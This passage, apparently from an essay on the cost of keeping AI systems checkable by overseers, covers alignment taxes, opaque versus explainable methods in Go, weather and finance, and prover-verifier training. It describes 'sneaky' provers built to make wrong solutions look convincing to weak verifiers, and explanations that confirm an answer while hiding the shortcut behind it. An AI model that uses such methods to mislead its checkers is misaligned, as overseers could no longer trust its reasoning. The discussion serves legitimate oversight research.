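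Real scoring models behave worse than this. In the 2022 experiments, the true reward eventually fell as the score rose, so either the noise did not fit the assumptions or something else was wrong. Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues (2026) found the same in *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment*. They generated 512 answers to each of 1,319 school mathematics problems with three language models and had a separate scoring model pick the best of *N*. As *N* increased, the score of the chosen answer kept rising, but the share of correct answers peaked and then fell.

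Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, show that there can also be a hard limit on what repeated attempts achieve. They let weaker language models rewrite a program until it passed a set of tests, then used more thorough hidden tests to check whether it was correct. More attempts can find a program that passes, but they cannot make a passing program more likely to be correct. To use invented percentages, if only 80 percent of a weak model's passing programs are correct, it can never match a stronger model that is right 85 percent of the time on its first try. In the experiments, several of the weaker models could not match GPT-4o with any amount of computation. When wrong programs were also penalized, the best number of attempts was often below 10. The limit does not apply to proofs checked by a proof checker, because it never accepts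 a wrong one. Seven hundred options help a restricted system only if its overseer's checking is nearly as reliable as a proof checker's.

The overseer also needs time to judge the options. If each takes an hour, 700 options take about four months of full-time work, and 2.2 million take more than a thousand years. It would be far better to improve the overseer, because one who learns enough to raise the checkable share from 25 to 64 percent has 700 options to judge instead of 2.2 million. But under the regress that Christiano described to Dai, the share may not rise at all.

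The model exaggerates the handicap by assuming that the unrestricted system knows *I* perfectly, when a real system has only learned to estimate it. If the overseer can see 25 percent of the variance and the unrestricted system can see 64 percent, the restricted system gets 0.5/0.8, or 63 percent, of its rival's value, instead of the half it would get against a rival with perfect knowledge.

### The handicap as a tax

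AI researchers often call what developers give up to make a system safe an *alignment tax*. The reference entry *Alignment Tax* describes two extremes. An aligned system loses no performance if there is no tax (*r* = 1 in the model) and all of it if the tax is at its maximum (*r* = 0).

*Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, by Jan Leike, who was then leading alignment research at OpenAI, proposes a way to quantify intermediate disadvantages. A *performance tax* is the performance a model loses through alignment, measured by the extra computation it needs at the time of use to recover that performance. If the model always has to generate two answers and keep the better one, the tax is 100 percent. By this measure, if computation goes mainly into generating options, the tax is 600 percent for the restricted system that needs 700 options instead of 100. With 25 percent checkable, the tax is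 about 2.2 million percent.

The model can also be run in reverse to find how much of the variance must be checkable for a given tax to be enough. Against a rival that considers 100 options, a tax of 100 percent is enough if about 83 percent of the variance is checkable, while a tax of 10 percent requires 97 percent. A commenter on the forum version of *Three kinds of competitiveness*, a post on AI safety proposals, wrote that amplification aims for an overhead of about 10 percent. If the model is roughly right, an amplified overseer would have to be able to check almost everything that matters. Leike thought that even 10 percent might be too much in a competitive market, though alignment research could perhaps tolerate a tax of ten or a hundred times.

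Leike's other two taxes fall on developers before anyone uses the system. The *development tax* covers researchers' time, computation and payments to people who give feedback. Leike guessed that developing InstructGPT, a version of the language model GPT-3 that OpenAI trained to follow instructions, had cost 5 to 20 percent as much as developing GPT-3. The *time-to-deployment tax* is the delay between having a raw trained model and having one aligned well enough to release. The delay was about nine months for GPT-3 and later about three, because OpenAI could reuse code and data. An overseer who spends months judging options during training adds to both taxes, but the company incurs them once per model, while the performance tax recurs with every use.

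Falling prices let us express a performance tax as a delay. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) studied the cost of running language models on science, mathematics and programming tests between April 2024 and November 2025. For the most cost-efficient models, the price of a given score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) finds about the same rate. At that rate, falling prices would offset a sevenfold cost in 10 to 15 months and a 22,000-fold cost in four to six years.

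This is how long the restricted system needs to match its rival's current performance at its rival's current cost. By then the rival will have improved. Gundlach and colleagues also found that the cost of running the best models was rising by a factor of 3 to 18 a year, as developers used larger models and longer reasoning. Epoch AI warned that the fall in prices may slow and that tests may overstate the abilities of small, cheap models.

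### Kinds of competitiveness

Whether a restricted system can stay competitive despite its disadvantage depends on what it is competing for. In *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, Hubinger (2020) assessed each proposal on two separate criteria. *Training competitiveness* is whether a team with a reasonable lead could train a system this way without losing that lead. *Performance competitiveness* is whether the finished system would do the jobs that people want advanced AI to do. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) later renamed training competitiveness "implementation competitiveness."

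Hubinger's assessment of amplification shows why it is useful to separate training competitiveness from performance competitiveness. He expected a system trained to imitate a person with AI assistants to be affordable to train for intellectual work but probably not for fine motor control. Training could also stall if the system never passed the overseer's safety checks, for example because it was too opaque. Performance depends on whether a large group of people who split up questions can solve the hardest problems. If those problems take flashes of insight that such a group cannot reproduce, the finished system will be inferior however cheaply developers can train it. In the worked model, the fraction *r* measures performance competitiveness, while the cost of the overseer's time during training is part of training competitiveness.

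A few weeks earlier, *Three kinds of competitiveness* (Kokotajlo, 2020) had divided competitiveness differently, into performance, cost and date. If one AI project could improve its own system explosively and take control, the date would decide the outcome. A system twice as capable at half the price would lose if it came 100 days late. If AI agents instead took over the economy gradually over decades, cost and performance would matter but a short delay would not. In a long political struggle between a few powerful factions, each would want the best AI advisers and care little about their cost. Costing seven times as much could therefore be trivial for a government that wants strategic advice but ruinous for a company that answers customers' emails.

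### From better choices to market share

In a gradual competition, better choices increase a firm's market share only if they make it grow faster. Suppose that firms with unrestricted systems start with a tenth of all capital and firms with restricted systems have the rest, a ratio of 1 to 9. If the unrestricted firms grow faster by a constant *d* per year, the ratio after *t* years is (1/9)*e*^(*dt*). The two groups have equal capital when *dt* = ln 9, or about 2.2. This takes 110 years with an advantage of 2 percentage points a year, and 22 years with 10 points. If the unrestricted firms start with only 1 percent, as in the example that Christiano took from Taylor, it takes 230 years with 2 points and 46 years with 10.

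Small advantages therefore leave a lot of time for overseers to improve or for governments to act. But growth rates in the AI industry can differ by far more than 10 points. According to Epoch AI, once each company had reached an annual rate of $1 billion, Anthropic's revenue grew about tenfold a year and OpenAI's about 3.4-fold. In the formula, this is an advantage of 108 points, which would turn a ratio of 1 to 9 into equality in two years. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) reports that Anthropic went from $1 billion to $9 billion during 2025 and reached $65 billion by the end of July 2026, when OpenAI was at about $40 billion. According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Beats OpenAI in Revenue for First Time* (2026), Anthropic overtook OpenAI in the second quarter of 2026. The exact date is uncertain because the two companies count some sales through cloud partners differently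 (Axios, *Anthropic and OpenAI's revenue chasm, explained*, 2026).

This rivalry shows only how quickly customers can move, not that unrestricted systems win, because neither company represents either restricted or unrestricted systems. It also shows why extrapolating a growth rate very far is unreliable. Epoch AI found that Anthropic's growth had already slowed to about sevenfold a year since July 2025, and noted that such high rates often fall as companies get bigger.

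### Rare large losses

Actions that nobody can check may also go badly wrong. Suppose that unrestricted firms have a 10-point advantage in ordinary years but run a yearly risk *p* of an accident that destroys half their capital. Halving capital changes its logarithm by ln 0.5, or −0.69, so the long-run advantage is 0.10 − 0.69*p*. If *p* is 5 percent, about 6.5 points remain, and equality takes 34 years instead of 22. The advantage disappears when *p* is about 14 percent. If *p* is 20 percent, the unrestricted firms typically lose ground, at a rate of nearly 4 points a year.

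That threshold applies to a single firm, or to many firms that have their accidents at the same time. If many firms have independent accidents, the lucky ones can grow enough to make up for the others, and unrestricted firms as a group still gain as long as *p* is below about 19 percent. Long-run averages can also mislead if the competition is short. A firm with a 1 percent yearly risk of losing everything will almost certainly fail eventually, but it has an 80 percent chance of surviving the 22 years it needs to catch up.

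These figures all assume that the firm pays for its own accidents. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) points out that many harms from AI fall on other people, and that companies have less reason to invest in safety when harms are spread out, delayed or hard to trace. Suppose the yearly risk is 20 percent but the firm bears only a quarter of the loss, so an accident costs it an eighth of its capital instead of half. Its advantage is then about 7 points, and it catches up in 30 years.

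An accident that harms everyone in proportion to what they own does not change the ratio between the two groups. The unrestricted firms keep their full 10 points and still draw level in 22 years, though the world is much poorer. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) treats the part of the danger that falls on others as a separate influence on racing between AI developers, alongside how heavily they discount the future and what they gain by winning. It also describes a model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms face a common risk of disaster. A low risk lets them race forever, while a high risk rules racing out. If the firms can hide their capabilities from each other, it is harder for them to keep to a slower pace.

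## Unexplained methods against explainable ones in games, weather and finance

In several fields, opaque methods have competed directly against methods that people understand, and the results are public. These contests show how much unexplained knowledge is worth in practice. They don't fully compare restricted systems with unrestricted ones, because no overseer approves each action. The explainable methods are only built on human knowledge, such as experts' moves or the laws of physics. But an overseer who insisted on understanding every move or forecast would have to rely on similar methods.

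### Go and chess

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from the AI company DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles in the board game Go. That version, AlphaGo Lee, first learned to predict the moves of human experts and then improved by playing against itself. Its 2017 successor, AlphaGo Zero, started from random moves and was given only the rules.

*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues) describes how AlphaGo Zero learned. A neural network takes in a position and outputs a probability for each possible move and an estimate of who will win. Before each move, the program runs 1,600 simulations of how the game might continue, guided by the network, and this search usually finds a better move than the network's first suggestion. Training then adjusts the network to predict both the move the search selected and the eventual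 winner, which makes the next search stronger. The loop resembles amplification, with a search in place of the person and the assistants, but nobody has to judge a move because the rules of Go determine who won.

After three days and 4.9 million games against itself, AlphaGo Zero beat AlphaGo Lee 100 games to 0. AlphaGo Lee's use of human data explains only part of this margin, because AlphaGo Zero also had a better network design. AlphaGo Master is a fairer comparison, because it had the same design and learning algorithm as AlphaGo Zero but started from human games and used some hand-crafted features. A larger AlphaGo Zero, trained for 40 days, beat it 89 games to 11.

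Silver and colleagues compared AlphaGo Zero with a network of the same design trained only to predict human moves. The human-trained network chose the same move as a professional player in 54.3 percent of positions, compared with 49.0 percent for AlphaGo Zero's network and 51.3 percent for its larger version. Yet AlphaGo Zero beat the human-trained player within its first day of training. It also predicted the winners of professionals' games more accurately, with an average squared error of 0.177 against 0.207. An overseer who rated moves by how closely they resembled an expert's would therefore have preferred the weaker player.

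The result probably exaggerates the handicap, because a sensible overseer would do more than look for resemblance. AlphaGo Zero rediscovered many of the standard corner sequences that professionals play and later preferred previously unknown variations. An expert could study a new variation, confirm that it works, and approve it, but that takes time, and the program was finding new ones within days.

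Chess has tested whether a person can still add anything to an opaque system. After losing to IBM's computer Deep Blue in 1997, the world champion Garry Kasparov promoted matches in which both players could consult a computer. In 1998 he drew one 3–3 with Veselin Topalov, whom he had beaten 4–0 without computers a month earlier. In 2005 two American amateurs with three computers won an online tournament open to any combination of people and machines, finishing ahead of grandmasters who also had computers. Kasparov credited the amateurs' skill at directing the machines.

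That skill was valuable while chess programs, or engines, had weaknesses that a person could spot. Engines are now far stronger than any human player. In correspondence chess, where players may consult engines for days over a single move, the great majority of games in recent world championship finals have been draws. This suggests that people now add little, but it does not prove that they add nothing, because two nearly perfect players would probably draw with or without human help.

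Even the successful teams of 2005 were not restricted systems, since they were free to play an engine's move without understanding it. A player who rejected every move he could not explain would almost certainly lose to the engine alone. He might learn to explain a few more moves, since researchers have taught grandmasters some concepts from AlphaZero, a successor of AlphaGo Zero that also plays chess.

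### Weather forecasting

In weather forecasting, the explainable method is much stronger. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) runs a physics-based model called the Integrated Forecasting System (IFS), which divides the atmosphere into a grid and solves equations for how air, heat and moisture move. Scientists know what each part of the model is meant to represent, though not everything in it follows from known physics. For example, Haiden (2026) describes a plan to tune a number that controls evaporation from tall vegetation, because tuning it improves the forecasts.

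In February 2025 ECMWF began regularly running a machine-learned model, the Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS), alongside its physics-based model. The AIFS learned to forecast from about 40 years of past weather. In July 2025 ECMWF added an ensemble version, which produces 51 forecasts to show the range of possible weather.

The machine-learned models are better than the physics-based ones by most measures, but not by a huge margin. *Evaluation of ECMWF forecasts* (Haiden, Janousek and colleagues, 2025) puts their lead in forecasting the upper atmosphere at about a third of a day, so their forecasts stay accurate for roughly eight hours longer. ECMWF's physics-based model, the IFS, has about the same lead over those of other forecasting centers. *Forecast performance 2025* (Haiden and Chevallier) reports that ECMWF's machine-learned model, the AIFS, typically has errors 5 to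 15 percent smaller than the IFS in the medium range. For rain and snow, this is equivalent to a lead of half a day to a day. ECMWF also reports that the AI ensemble produces a forecast more than ten times as fast as the physics-based one.

The physics-based model remains in use despite this competition and continues to improve. An upgrade in November 2024 brought the largest gain in its upper-air ensemble scores since 2011. Haiden and colleagues found that the gap between the two kinds of model tends to shrink unless developers retrain the machine-learned ones on newer data.

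ECMWF has practical reasons for running both the AIFS and the IFS. Its *2025 forecast evaluation met with positive feedback* explains that the AIFS works on a 31-kilometer grid and the IFS on a 9-kilometer one, and calls the IFS indispensable for fine detail and for processes that link the atmosphere to the rest of the Earth system. The AIFS also depends on the IFS, because it needs a physics-based estimate of the current weather as a starting point and because most of its training data comes from a reconstruction of past weather that an older version of the IFS produced.

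This dependence caused trouble in May 2026, when ECMWF upgraded the IFS again. In *Farewell to the external AI models*, Ben Bouallègue, Raoult and Chantry (2026) tested how AI models would perform when they started from the upgraded system's estimate of the weather. The physics-based forecasts improved. Huawei's Pangu-Weather and Nvidia's FourCastNet did about as well as before, but Google DeepMind's GraphCast, Microsoft's Aurora and the existing version of the AIFS got worse. ECMWF stopped running the outside companies' models in real time, partly for this reason and partly because newer models had overtaken them.

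ECMWF kept the AIFS but had to retrain it. *Adapting the AIFS for 50r1* (Chantry, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes adding five months of data from a prototype of the upgraded IFS. This helped, but when measured against ECMWF's own estimate of the weather, the retrained model's errors for Arctic surface temperature were still up to 30 percent larger than the old model's had been before the upgrade. Measured against actual observations, the AI ensemble still generally beat the physics-based one there. A model's past success is evidence of how well it works under the conditions at the time. People who understand why a method works can often predict which changes will break it, but ECMWF had to run a two-month experiment to find out for its AI models.

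Faults are also harder to repair in a model that nobody fully understands. For example, the AI ensemble sometimes forecasts snow that should not be there. Magnusson, an ECMWF scientist, notes that solving such problems takes different strategies than it would in a physics-based model.

### Extreme weather

The comparison is more complicated for dangerous weather, when forecasts matter most. The AIFS predicts the paths of tropical cyclones much better than the IFS does, but it usually underestimates their strength. *Comparing AIFS and high-resolution IFS (4.4km) simulations for 2-m temperature extremes* (Gascón, 2026) found that for extreme cold in Europe, the AIFS was better on flat land and mountain tops but worse in valleys. At one valley weather station, it missed the cold air that collects on winter nights and was 5.3°C too warm on average, while the IFS was 0.6°C too warm. For extreme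 heat in mountainous areas, the AIFS predicted slightly more of the events but gave many more false alarms.

*Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, April 2026) reported that the IFS, a physics-based model, beat leading AI models at forecasting record heat, cold and wind. The AI models underestimated how often records would be broken and by how much. One would expect this if an opaque method had learned patterns from past weather and could not apply them to more extreme weather.

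But another explanation is that developers had trained those models to give a single forecast with the smallest possible squared error, and the best forecast by that standard is an average. Suppose the record is 40°C and the model's information implies equal chances of 36°C and 42°C. It will forecast 39°C, which is below the record, although the chance of a new record is 50 percent. The IFS run in the comparison showed one possible course of the weather, not an average, so it could forecast 42°C.

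The scoring method also mattered. Zhang also co-wrote *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (Biegert, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which compared several ways of scoring the same forecasts. The IFS tended to win on scores that counted only occasions when a record fell. Such scores don't penalize false alarms, so a model can do better on them by predicting extremes too often. The AI models generally won on scores that also counted false alarms, although one of these can penalize a false alarm three times as heavily as a miss. The AI models' errors were mostly missed records, while the IFS's were mostly false alarms. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) found that the AI forecasts were more informative about extremes in most settings after the same statistical correction was applied to every model's forecasts.

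Ensembles avoid the problem with averages because they give each outcome a probability. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) compares forecasts of record heat over land in 2022 from two AI ensembles, ECMWF's physics-based ensemble, and a version of that physics-based ensemble with a standard statistical correction.

| Ensemble | Improvement in predicting records three days ahead | Records hotter than every forecast in the ensemble | Records observed for each one predicted |
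|---|---|---|---|
| Physics-based | (baseline) | 39–45% | 1.48 |
| Physics-based, with correction | 14% | 9–16% | 0.72 |
| WeatherGen (AI) | 21% | 11–21% | about 0.95 |
| WeatherNext 2 (AI) | 24% | 9–17% | 0.97 |

The correction reduced the number of completely missed records to about the AI models' level, but only by making the ensemble predict too many records. The AI ensembles predicted about the right number. Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the record*, also found that AI ensembles did better on record heat and cold. For wind, their advantage faded as the records became more extreme and the forecasts reached further ahead. So the failure that Zhang and colleagues found in April came at least partly from what developers had trained the models to produce, and not from a general inability of opaque methods to go beyond past experience.

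ECMWF is also combining the two kinds of model. Polichtchouk, Lang and colleagues (2026), in *Hybrid ensemble forecasting combining physics-based and machine-learning predictions through spectral nudging*, ran the physics-based model on its fine grid but continually pulled its largest weather patterns, those more than about 2,000 kilometers across, toward the AI forecast. The hybrid stayed accurate for up to two days longer than the physics-based model in the tropics and about half a day longer elsewhere. Surface forecasts improved by up to 15 percent when measured against ECMWF's own estimate of the weather, but typically by only 1 to 3 percent when measured against weather stations. The hybrid gives up some explainability for this accuracy, because an opaque model steers the large-scale patterns while the physics-based model supplies the detail.

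### Stock returns

Stock prices are much harder to predict than the weather, and simple formulas have long struggled to do better than a guess based on the historical average. In *Empirical Asset Pricing via Machine Learning* (2020), the financial economists Shihao Gu, Bryan Kelly and Dacheng Xiu tested whether machine learning could do better, using six decades of data on nearly 30,000 American stocks. They compared it with an explainable method, a linear regression using each company's size, accounting value relative to market price, and recent returns. In years not used to fit the models, the regression explained 0.16 percent of the variation in the next month's returns, while the best neural network explained 0.40 percent.

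Both figures are tiny, but an investor can apply a small advantage to thousands of stocks. Gu, Kelly and Xiu simulated buying the stocks with the highest predicted returns and betting against those with the lowest. With a neural network's predictions, the strategy had an annual Sharpe ratio (average return above the risk-free rate, divided by volatility) of 1.35 before trading costs, more than twice the ratio with the three-fact regression. Giving the linear regression all of the roughly 900 predictors made it much less accurate than a forecast of zero for every stock, because it fitted noise.

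Kelly later made a bolder claim with Semyon Malamud and Kangying Zhou. In their 2024 paper, *The Virtue of Complexity in Return Prediction*, they argued that return forecasts improve as models get larger, even when a model has far more adjustable numbers than observations. In one example, they turned 15 well-known predictors into 12,000 random combinations and fitted a model to only 12 months of data. The model still seemed useful for deciding when to hold stocks.

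Several economists disputed this. *(Mis)Understanding Benign Overfitting in Equity Return Prediction* (2026) cites critical papers by Berk (2023), Buncic (2025), Cartea, Jin and Shi (2025), and Nagel (2025), and a reply by Kelly and Malamud (2025). Stefan Nagel of the University of Chicago showed that when the combinations vastly outnumber the months, such a model's forecast becomes a weighted average of the past year's returns, with more weight on months that resemble the present. Within a single year, those are usually the most recent months. The model therefore worked mostly like rules traders have used for decades, which bet that recent returns will continue and bet less when markets are volatile.

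Nagel's result does not affect the 2020 comparison, which used far more data. But it shows that a model that seems to have learned something too complicated to explain may have learned only a simple rule. An overseer who investigated such a model would lose nothing by replacing it with the rule.

*The Virtue of Sparsity in Complexity* (2026) reports that a model using a few features selected from a huge number eventually gets a better Sharpe ratio than one using them all. With 180 months of data, however, the selective model still had the lower ratio at 180,000 candidate features. A few features chosen from so many are also not necessarily easier to explain.

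Success on past data may also not last. *Algometrics* (2026) points out that a trading model changes the market it is trying to predict, and that its signals may lose their value once others copy them. An opaque model's lead in finance is probably real, but it is small in absolute terms, and competitors can eliminate it.

### Where simple models keep up

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) that unexplained methods have no lead over explainable ones in many important applications. She calls it a myth that more accurate models must be harder to understand. Her claim is chiefly about structured data, that is, tables whose columns already have a clear meaning, such as age or income. On such data she finds little difference in performance between neural networks and much simpler models,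 provided the analyst prepares the data well.

One of Rudin's examples is COMPAS, a commercial product that American courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. Its formula is secret and needs more than 130 facts about each person. A model with three if-then rules, which uses only age and the number of past crimes, is equally accurate. The simple model also leaves less room for mistakes. Rudin calculates that if clerks mistype 1 percent of the entries, more than half of COMPAS forms will contain an error. She suggests that COMPAS is still used because there is no obvious way to make money from three public rules.

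In another project, Rudin helped to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid. On a fixed set of data, the choice of algorithm changed accuracy by at most 1 percent. Understanding the models improved accuracy more, because the team could read them, notice problems in the data, correct the data and start again. The most accurate models at the end were simple ones.

Later comparisons support a weaker version of her claim. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) describes a study of 16 classification tasks from drug research in which opaque models were more accurate, but only by a limited amount. Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, ran 16 interpretable methods on 216 real datasets. They compared these methods only with one another, so the benchmark does not directly measure how much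 accuracy is lost by choosing an interpretable model over an opaque one. It does show that the choice of interpretable method matters. Two of the more flexible methods consistently did best in tasks that predict a number, while the best method for sorting cases into two classes varied from one dataset to the next. The methods that search most extensively for a simple model also took much longer to train.

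*XNNTab* (2025) compares opaque and interpretable models on seven datasets, scoring their predictions from 0 to 1. On one dataset, logistic regression, a simple weighted sum, scored 0.701 and the best opaque model scored 0.716. On another, logistic regression scored 0.358 and the best opaque model scored 0.974. A decision tree, which people can also read, scored 0.932 on that second dataset, so most of the gap came from choosing the wrong kind of simple model. The paper's own method, a neural network designed to be interpretable, came within about 0.02 of the best opaque model on six of the seven datasets and was 0.064 behind on the other. How well people would understand such a network is harder to measure.

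### What makes the gap large or small

An opaque method gains most when there are useful patterns that people have not put into words and enough reliable results to learn them from. Go has both, since the value of a position depends on patterns across the whole board, and self-play provided millions of games, each with a definite winner. Weather forecasters also have plenty of data, but they already had good equations, so machine learning improved on their methods but did not far surpass them. Finance may have many patterns that nobody has named, but the results are so noisy that a model can easily learn a false one. In a table like the one for predicting arrests, the columns people chose already capture much of the useful information, and what remains may be unpredictable.

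The value of an advantage also depends on how a field rewards it. AlphaGo Zero's Elo rating was 327 points above AlphaGo Master's, so it should win about 87 percent of their games. Since only winning counts, the weaker program is of little use in a match. A weather forecast with errors 10 percent larger is still useful to almost everyone. In the stock market, explaining an extra quarter of a percentage point of variation more than doubled the Sharpe ratio. So a restricted system that knows nearly as much as its rival could lose badly in one field but keep most of its users in another.

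In all these fields, the results are known fairly soon. A game of Go ends within hours, a medium-range forecast can be compared with the actual weather within 15 days, and a monthly return is known after a month. Even an arrest usually becomes known within a few years. An overseer who accepts a good record as reason enough to trust a method can therefore use an opaque one, as ECMWF does. The contests show what people lose by insisting on an explanation, but they don't show what people would lose if they could check neither the explanation nor the result.

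Where results come late or never, a system would have to rely on what Christiano called transfer. The closest test of transfer in these fields is forecasting record-breaking weather, because a model has seen few or no examples as extreme in the same place. Between April and October 2026, specialists working largely from public forecasts reached opposite conclusions about which kind of model was better at forecasting such weather.

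## What checkable reasoning costs language models

The contests in games, weather and finance compare methods that differ in many ways. Language models allow a cleaner comparison, because developers can train the same model either just to give correct answers or to give them in a form that somebody can check. They can then measure how much accuracy the model loses, or how much more computation it needs, when its answers must be checkable.

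Most of these experiments concern a model's *chain of thought*, the text in which it works through a problem before answering. A language model produces text in tokens, each a word or part of a word, and does a limited amount of calculation for each one. Hashim (2026), in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, compares the chain of thought to a scratchpad. The model writes down an intermediate result and reads it back as input for the next step.

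An overseer can read the scratchpad too, either to check the answer or to find out what the model is doing. Like a teacher marking a pupil's work, an overseer checking the answer needs only sound working, even if the model guessed the answer and wrote the working afterwards. But an explanation composed afterwards may be worthless for finding out what the model is doing, as it may be to an auditor who reads a company's emails to learn why its managers acted as they did. The two uses can therefore place quite different demands on a model.

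### The legibility tax

In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI measured what language models lose when their reasoning must be checkable. They used models from the GPT-4 family and a set of school mathematics problems. As a baseline, they rewarded only correct final answers in reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many solutions and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. The model became accurate, but its solutions grew longer because it solved each problem in several ways. Later in training, the solutions became largely unintelligible, although the answers were still correct.

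The researchers then gave contractors 45 seconds per solution to judge whether it was valid. The contractors could reliably tell correct solutions from incorrect ones when the solutions came from the model before this training. They were slower and less accurate with solutions from the trained model, especially on problems that the model often got wrong, where a check is most useful.

The alternative was a *prover-verifier game*, which Anil and colleagues had proposed in 2021. A large model, the prover, writes solutions, and a much smaller one, the verifier, scores how likely they are to be correct. In each round, the verifier first trains to score correct solutions higher than incorrect ones. The prover then trains in two roles. The "helpful" role most rewards correct solutions that the verifier scores highly, and the "sneaky" role most rewards incorrect ones that it scores highly. In the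 next round, a new verifier trains on solutions from both roles, which makes it less likely to give incorrect solutions high scores. The helpful prover therefore can't rely for long on solutions that are merely persuasive.

In the ideal outcome, the helpful prover always gives a correct solution that the verifier accepts (*completeness*), and the verifier rejects every incorrect solution that any prover of the same kind could write (*soundness*). Kirchner and colleagues proved that an idealized version of the game has an equilibrium exactly when both conditions hold, but real networks can only approximate these conditions.

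After several rounds, contractors could judge the helpful prover's solutions about as well as the original model's, and the prover was much more accurate than the original model. But it was still less accurate than the model trained only for correctness. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) puts the prover's accuracy at about 60 percent and the other model's at about 80 percent. This gap of about 20 percentage points is the *legibility tax*, the accuracy lost when developers train a model to give solutions that a weaker checker can verify.

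Making up this loss probably takes more than twice the computation. If a model solves 60 percent of problems and its attempts are independent, two attempts produce at least one correct solution 84 percent of the time (1 − 0.4²), so doubling the computation would be enough. But a model tends to fail repeatedly on the same problems, and somebody still has to pick the correct solution out of the two.

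Training worked when the verifier had originally been trained with between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the computation used for the prover. When the verifier had only a ten-thousandth, training became unstable and produced weak provers whose solutions were hard to read. When the verifier was as large as the prover, the provers were strong, but their solutions were again hard to read. Kirchner and colleagues could not rule out that better settings would have helped. They also suspected that a verifier may be too weak to check anything. If so, an overseer that falls further behind its systems in each round, as in the regress that Christiano described to Dai, would eventually lose the benefit of this kind of training.

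Training against a small model in the experiment also made the solutions easier for people to judge, which the researchers had not taken for granted. Developers might therefore use small models as cheap substitutes for human readers.

Two features of the design limit what the 20 points mean. The contractors had less than a minute, and an overseer with an hour could check far more difficult solutions. Training also relied on problems with known answers, because the prover's rewards and the verifier's training both depended on those answers. Kirchner and colleagues called this the easier case. The experiment therefore measures the loss from making knowledge readable when people could already confirm it another way, and nobody can run it in the same form on questions without an answer key.

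### Separating the answer from the proof

A prover in this game has to find the answer and explain it in the same text. A good method for finding an answer, such as trying several approaches and seeing where they agree, may make a poor explanation. Kirchner and colleagues suggested that separating the two tasks might remove the conflict.

Kim and Lee tried this with much smaller models. They first trained a *solver* only to get the right answer. Then they froze it and trained a *translator* to rewrite the solver's solution in a form that a verifier can check. The translator must end with the same answer as the solver. As in the older game, a sneaky counterpart writes convincing arguments for wrong answers, and the verifier learns to tell the difference. The solver and translator were both versions of Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, and the verifier had 1.5 billion.

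| System | Correct answers on 1,024 test problems |
|---|---|
| Model before training | 9.6% |
| Solver trained for correctness | 57.0% |
| Solver's solutions after translation | 56.9% |
| Prover trained by a method like the older one | 22.3% |

The translation lowered accuracy by a tenth of a percentage point, or about one problem in the test. The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8 percent of the time.

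That figure measures faithfulness in Kim and Lee's narrow sense, since the training compares only the final answers. Suppose the solver reaches 42 by noticing that problems with this wording usually have that answer. The translator can write an ordinary derivation that ends in 42, and it will count as perfectly faithful. An auditor could use the derivation to confirm the answer but would learn nothing about the shortcut, which might fail on the next problem.

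The method also needs a derivation to exist. In mathematics, a true answer usually has a proof that somebody could write, however the solver reached it. If the solver's knowledge instead resembles Christiano's stock-market table, whose forecasts work for no reason anyone can give, the translator could only produce a plausible story, and the verifier would need another way to know whether the forecast was right.

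The translator must keep the solver's answer even when it is wrong, so in the idealized game it argues for the wrong answer as well as it can, and the verifier has to catch the error. Kim and Lee instead used a reward that turned negative when the translator argued convincingly for a wrong answer. This discourages misleading proofs, but it again requires a training set with known answers.

Kim and Lee's evidence that legibility improved is qualitative. They published samples and observed that the texts generally became shorter and more structured, but they did not test whether people could judge the translations. Their comparison with the older method is also weaker than it looks, because their version of that method gave the prover no room to reason before writing its proof. It scored only 22.3 percent, and Kim and Lee acknowledged that the lack of prior reasoning could have been another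 main cause of this poor accuracy. An ordinary prover with a private scratchpad might have done much better.

Even if the system keeps its full accuracy, it has to generate a translation after the solution, and developers have to train two additional models. A translation as long as the solution doubles the amount of text, which is a performance tax of roughly 100 percent by Leike's measure. A shorter translation reduces the tax. For many uses, generating the extra text would be much better than losing 20 points of accuracy, and the system could do it only when somebody wants to check the answer.

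### Rewarding steps or results

Both of these experiments score a solution as a whole. Developers can instead score each step, which is called *process supervision*, while *outcome supervision* scores only the result. Process supervision is close to the rule for a restricted system, because a step earns a good rating only if the overseer can see that it is good.

Early experiments suggested that rewarding a model's reasoning steps takes more human labor but doesn't reduce accuracy. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind, 2022) compared this approach with rewarding only final answers, using school mathematics. Rewarding only final answers led to about as many correct answers and needed far less labeling, but models trained that way more often reached a correct answer through faulty reasoning. Avoiding this required human judgments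 of the steps or a scoring model that had learned to imitate such judgments. Together, the paper's methods reduced the share of wrong final answers from the previous best of 16.8 percent to 12.7 percent, and the share of correct-answer solutions containing a reasoning error from 14.0 to 3.4 percent.

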